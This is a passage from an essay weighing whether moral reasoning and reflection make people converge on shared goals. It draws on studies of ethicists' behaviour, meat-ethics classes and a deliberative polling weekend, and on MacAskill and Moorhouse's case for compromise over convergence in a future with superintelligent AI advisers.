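Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would want the same things to happen in any given situation. Such people would have no false beliefs, know all the relevant facts, and have made their desires coherent. Smith pointed to earlier disputes over slavery and women's rights, in which argument had helped produce wide agreement. Parfit similarly predicted in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would reach similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences such as self-interest.

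If Smith is right, the full-information test is harder to apply, because perfect reasoning would change the goals that the test holds fixed. A coup by a power-hungry general would then count as an error, but it would not necessarily be easier to prevent, since the general might never do the reasoning.

The main objection to Smith is that people can make their desires coherent in different ways. Suppose two people hate cruelty to dogs but don't mind cruelty to pigs, and both realise that they can't justify the difference. One starts to hate cruelty to pigs too, while the other stops minding cruelty to dogs. Both are now more consistent, but they disagree more than before. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula whose overriding aim is to make others suffer, and it is hard to say what mistake in reasoning this Caligula has made.

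Another weakness of Parfit's prediction as a basis for hope is that it concerns only what people would believe, and someone can sincerely believe that an act is wrong and do it anyway.

### Do ethics professors behave better?

If moral reasoning reliably changed people's conduct, we would expect to see the effect in ethics professors. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments at American universities. The survey asked first for their moral opinions and then about their own behaviour.

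| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating mammals' meat is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say they never eat it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Think it bad not to be marked as an organ donor on one's driving licence | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Are marked as an organ donor | 68% | 65% | 69% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating meat. But the difference in how many in each group had eaten meat the night before was small enough to be chance. Ethicists were about twice as likely to say they never ate meat. Philosophical arguments may have persuaded a minority of them, or ethics may attract vegetarians.

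Professors' accounts of their own behaviour are not very reliable. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent many of them three emails that seemed to come from students. Of 122 professors who had claimed to answer every student email, only 31% answered all three. Ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields answered about equally often.

Other evidence also fails to show that ethicists behave better than other academics. According to *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, 8.5% of the ethics books off the shelf in academic libraries were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books, though students may have kept some of them. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2019), which repeated the survey in German-speaking countries, found one exception in vegetarianism, on which ethicists held stricter views and also reported behaving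 better.

These comparisons can't show how the ethicists would have behaved if they had never studied ethics. They may have started out worse than their colleagues and improved, though there is no particular reason to think so. Researchers can deal with this problem experimentally by teaching ethics to some people and comparing them with others who weren't taught it.

### A class about eating meat

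*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports such an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. About half the students read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch a video of factory farms. The others did the same with an argument for giving to charity. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer expected the class on meat to change what students bought, while Eric Schwitzgebel expected no measurable effect.

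Campus restaurants supplied receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat, both among students who went on to discuss meat and among the others. Afterwards the figure fell to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. The drop seemed to last at least several weeks. Most of it came from many students eating somewhat less meat, and only one student clearly seemed to have become a vegetarian.

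The result has some weaknesses. The researchers couldn't assign all the students at random, and every assistant who taught the classes on meat was a vegetarian. A second test, using free restaurant vouchers, found no difference between the groups, though students redeemed only a third of the vouchers.

However, when Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated the study with assistants who had a variety of diets, they found a similar fall, from 51% to 42% (*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 2023). They also describe a study by Andrew Jalil and colleagues (2020), in which economics students learned how meat affects the climate and their health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of the students' purchases, then slowly returned to about its earlier level by the end of the year.

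So a single class can change behaviour a little, but this doesn't show that it changed anyone's ultimate goals. Most of the students probably disliked animal suffering already, and the article may have reminded them that their lunch contributed to it. If so, Hume could explain the result as easily as Smith. It is also unclear how much of the change was due to the arguments. After the class, 43% of the students who had discussed meat called eating factory-farmed meat unethical, compared with 29% of the others. But students' opinions on this explained less than 2% of the variation in how much meat they bought. Seeing other people take vegetarianism seriously may have mattered as much as the reasoning.

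The other half of the experiment suggests that more demanding arguments may not persuade. These students read Singer's argument that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a life. Afterwards, they were less inclined to say they would avoid expensive luxuries than the students who had discussed meat. They may have resented the argument, or understood better how much it asked of them. A ruler asked by an adviser to give up power has far more to lose than a student deciding whether to eat meat.

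### A weekend of political discussion

Few of the students had a personal opponent in the debate about meat. In September 2019, the organisers of "America in One Room" brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend. The voters questioned panels of experts and met in groups of about 13 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, using briefing papers that experts on both sides had checked. A control group of 844 people answered the same survey questions but didn't attend.

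*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that Republicans and Democrats had been sharply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals and moved closer together on 20 of those. Support for the toughest immigration proposals moved by about 40 percentage points among Republicans, as did support for the most ambitious redistribution plans among Democrats. The control group hardly changed.

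Ten months later, the participants had moved much of the way back towards their original positions, and their remaining overall change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's. By then they had returned to their usual friends and news sources in the middle of an election campaign. A tool that people consult every day might have a more lasting effect than one weekend. The effect of the AI conversations that weakened belief in conspiracy theories was just as strong after two months, but the researchers didn't follow those people for ten months.

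The weekend may have had a longer effect on voting. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The difference is equivalent to 12 in every 100 people switching from Trump to Biden. Fishkin and colleagues think the discussions made people more politically engaged, and participants did follow the campaign more closely. But in their analysis, the changes in policy views over the weekend raised the chance of voting for Biden by only about 2 percentage points, so much of the gap remains unexplained.

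Talking to other people seems to have been important. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) note in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that in earlier events of this kind, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. An AI adviser that only supplies facts might therefore change few opinions, although people in Gilens's survey experiments did change their views after reading a single fact. An AI that arranged discussions between opponents might change more.

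The participants may have moved closer on policy without changing their ultimate goals. A Republican and a Democrat who both want a prosperous country can agree on a tax once they agree on what it would do. Estimates of how people would vote if they were better informed have the same limitation, since they measure choices rather than ultimate goals.

### Convergence or compromise

Even if a weekend changes little, people with superintelligent advisers could reflect for much longer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, asks whether such reflection would lead most people to the same goals. According to an earlier essay in the same series, "Better Futures", only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible, so people with slightly different ideals could each regard the other's perfect world as a great loss.

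MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would lead people to agree. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for. One person might want a life of constant bliss and another a life of achievement, and technology would let them move further apart.

They compare reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk in directions one degree apart will be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. The analogy assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place. If there are moral truths that anyone can discover by thinking, more reflection could bring people closer together. But those truths might be so strange that people wouldn't want to act on them, or would avoid learning them.

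Past moral progress is weaker evidence for convergence than Smith suggests, because argument was not its only cause. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government. Its members' beliefs followed, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Groups such as women and workers could also protest on their own behalf, which farm animals can't do and some future AI systems may not do.

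Greater wealth doesn't seem to make people much more generous either. Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion. A 5% return on that would be $800 billion a year. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved, though neither has changed their values. On a much larger scale, people with conventional ideas of a good life could have our galaxy, while those who want as much happiness as possible could have the others.

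But caring about something makes a person vulnerable to threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he pays her. An AI that helped Alice understand Bob's values would make her better at threatening him. Compromise could also fail if only a few people held power, because they would have little need to bargain with anyone else.

These considerations led MacAskill to raise his personal estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives, from less than 1% as good as it could be to 5–10%. Preventing a catastrophe requires much less agreement than reaching the best possible future. Someone who wants endless bliss and someone who wants achievement can both oppose a nuclear war that would prevent both.

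### Who rules and who is safe?

People with similar values can sometimes find it harder to compromise than people with different ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who both care most about worship but follow different gods. Each wants to use the same resources in a way the other finds worthless, whereas someone who mainly cares about the environment might make a deal with either.

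Wanting exactly the same thing can be worse still. In a joke Kant told, King Francis I of France says that he and his rival, the emperor Charles V, want the same thing, meaning that each wants Milan.

Moral agreement might not settle such a dispute. Two governments could sincerely believe that a government should protect its own citizens first. If only one of them can control the first superintelligence, each will conclude from this principle that it should be the one. People may also value governing themselves, and object to foreign rule even if it would give them exactly the laws they want.

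Suppose instead that both governments are completely impartial and want the same future for everyone. Neither would then have reason to care which of them was in charge, as long as each knew the other's values and trusted its competence. But a hostile government would also claim to be impartial, so each would have reason to doubt the other. In a stag hunt, two governments with identical values could still attack each other out of fear.

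Even if two governments could read each other's minds today, neither could be sure who would be in power later. If a government with good values has a 5% chance each year of losing power to one without them, the chance of this happening within 20 years is 64%. A neighbour who fully trusted the present leaders would still have good reason to want inspections, and limits on what their successors could order an obedient AI to do.
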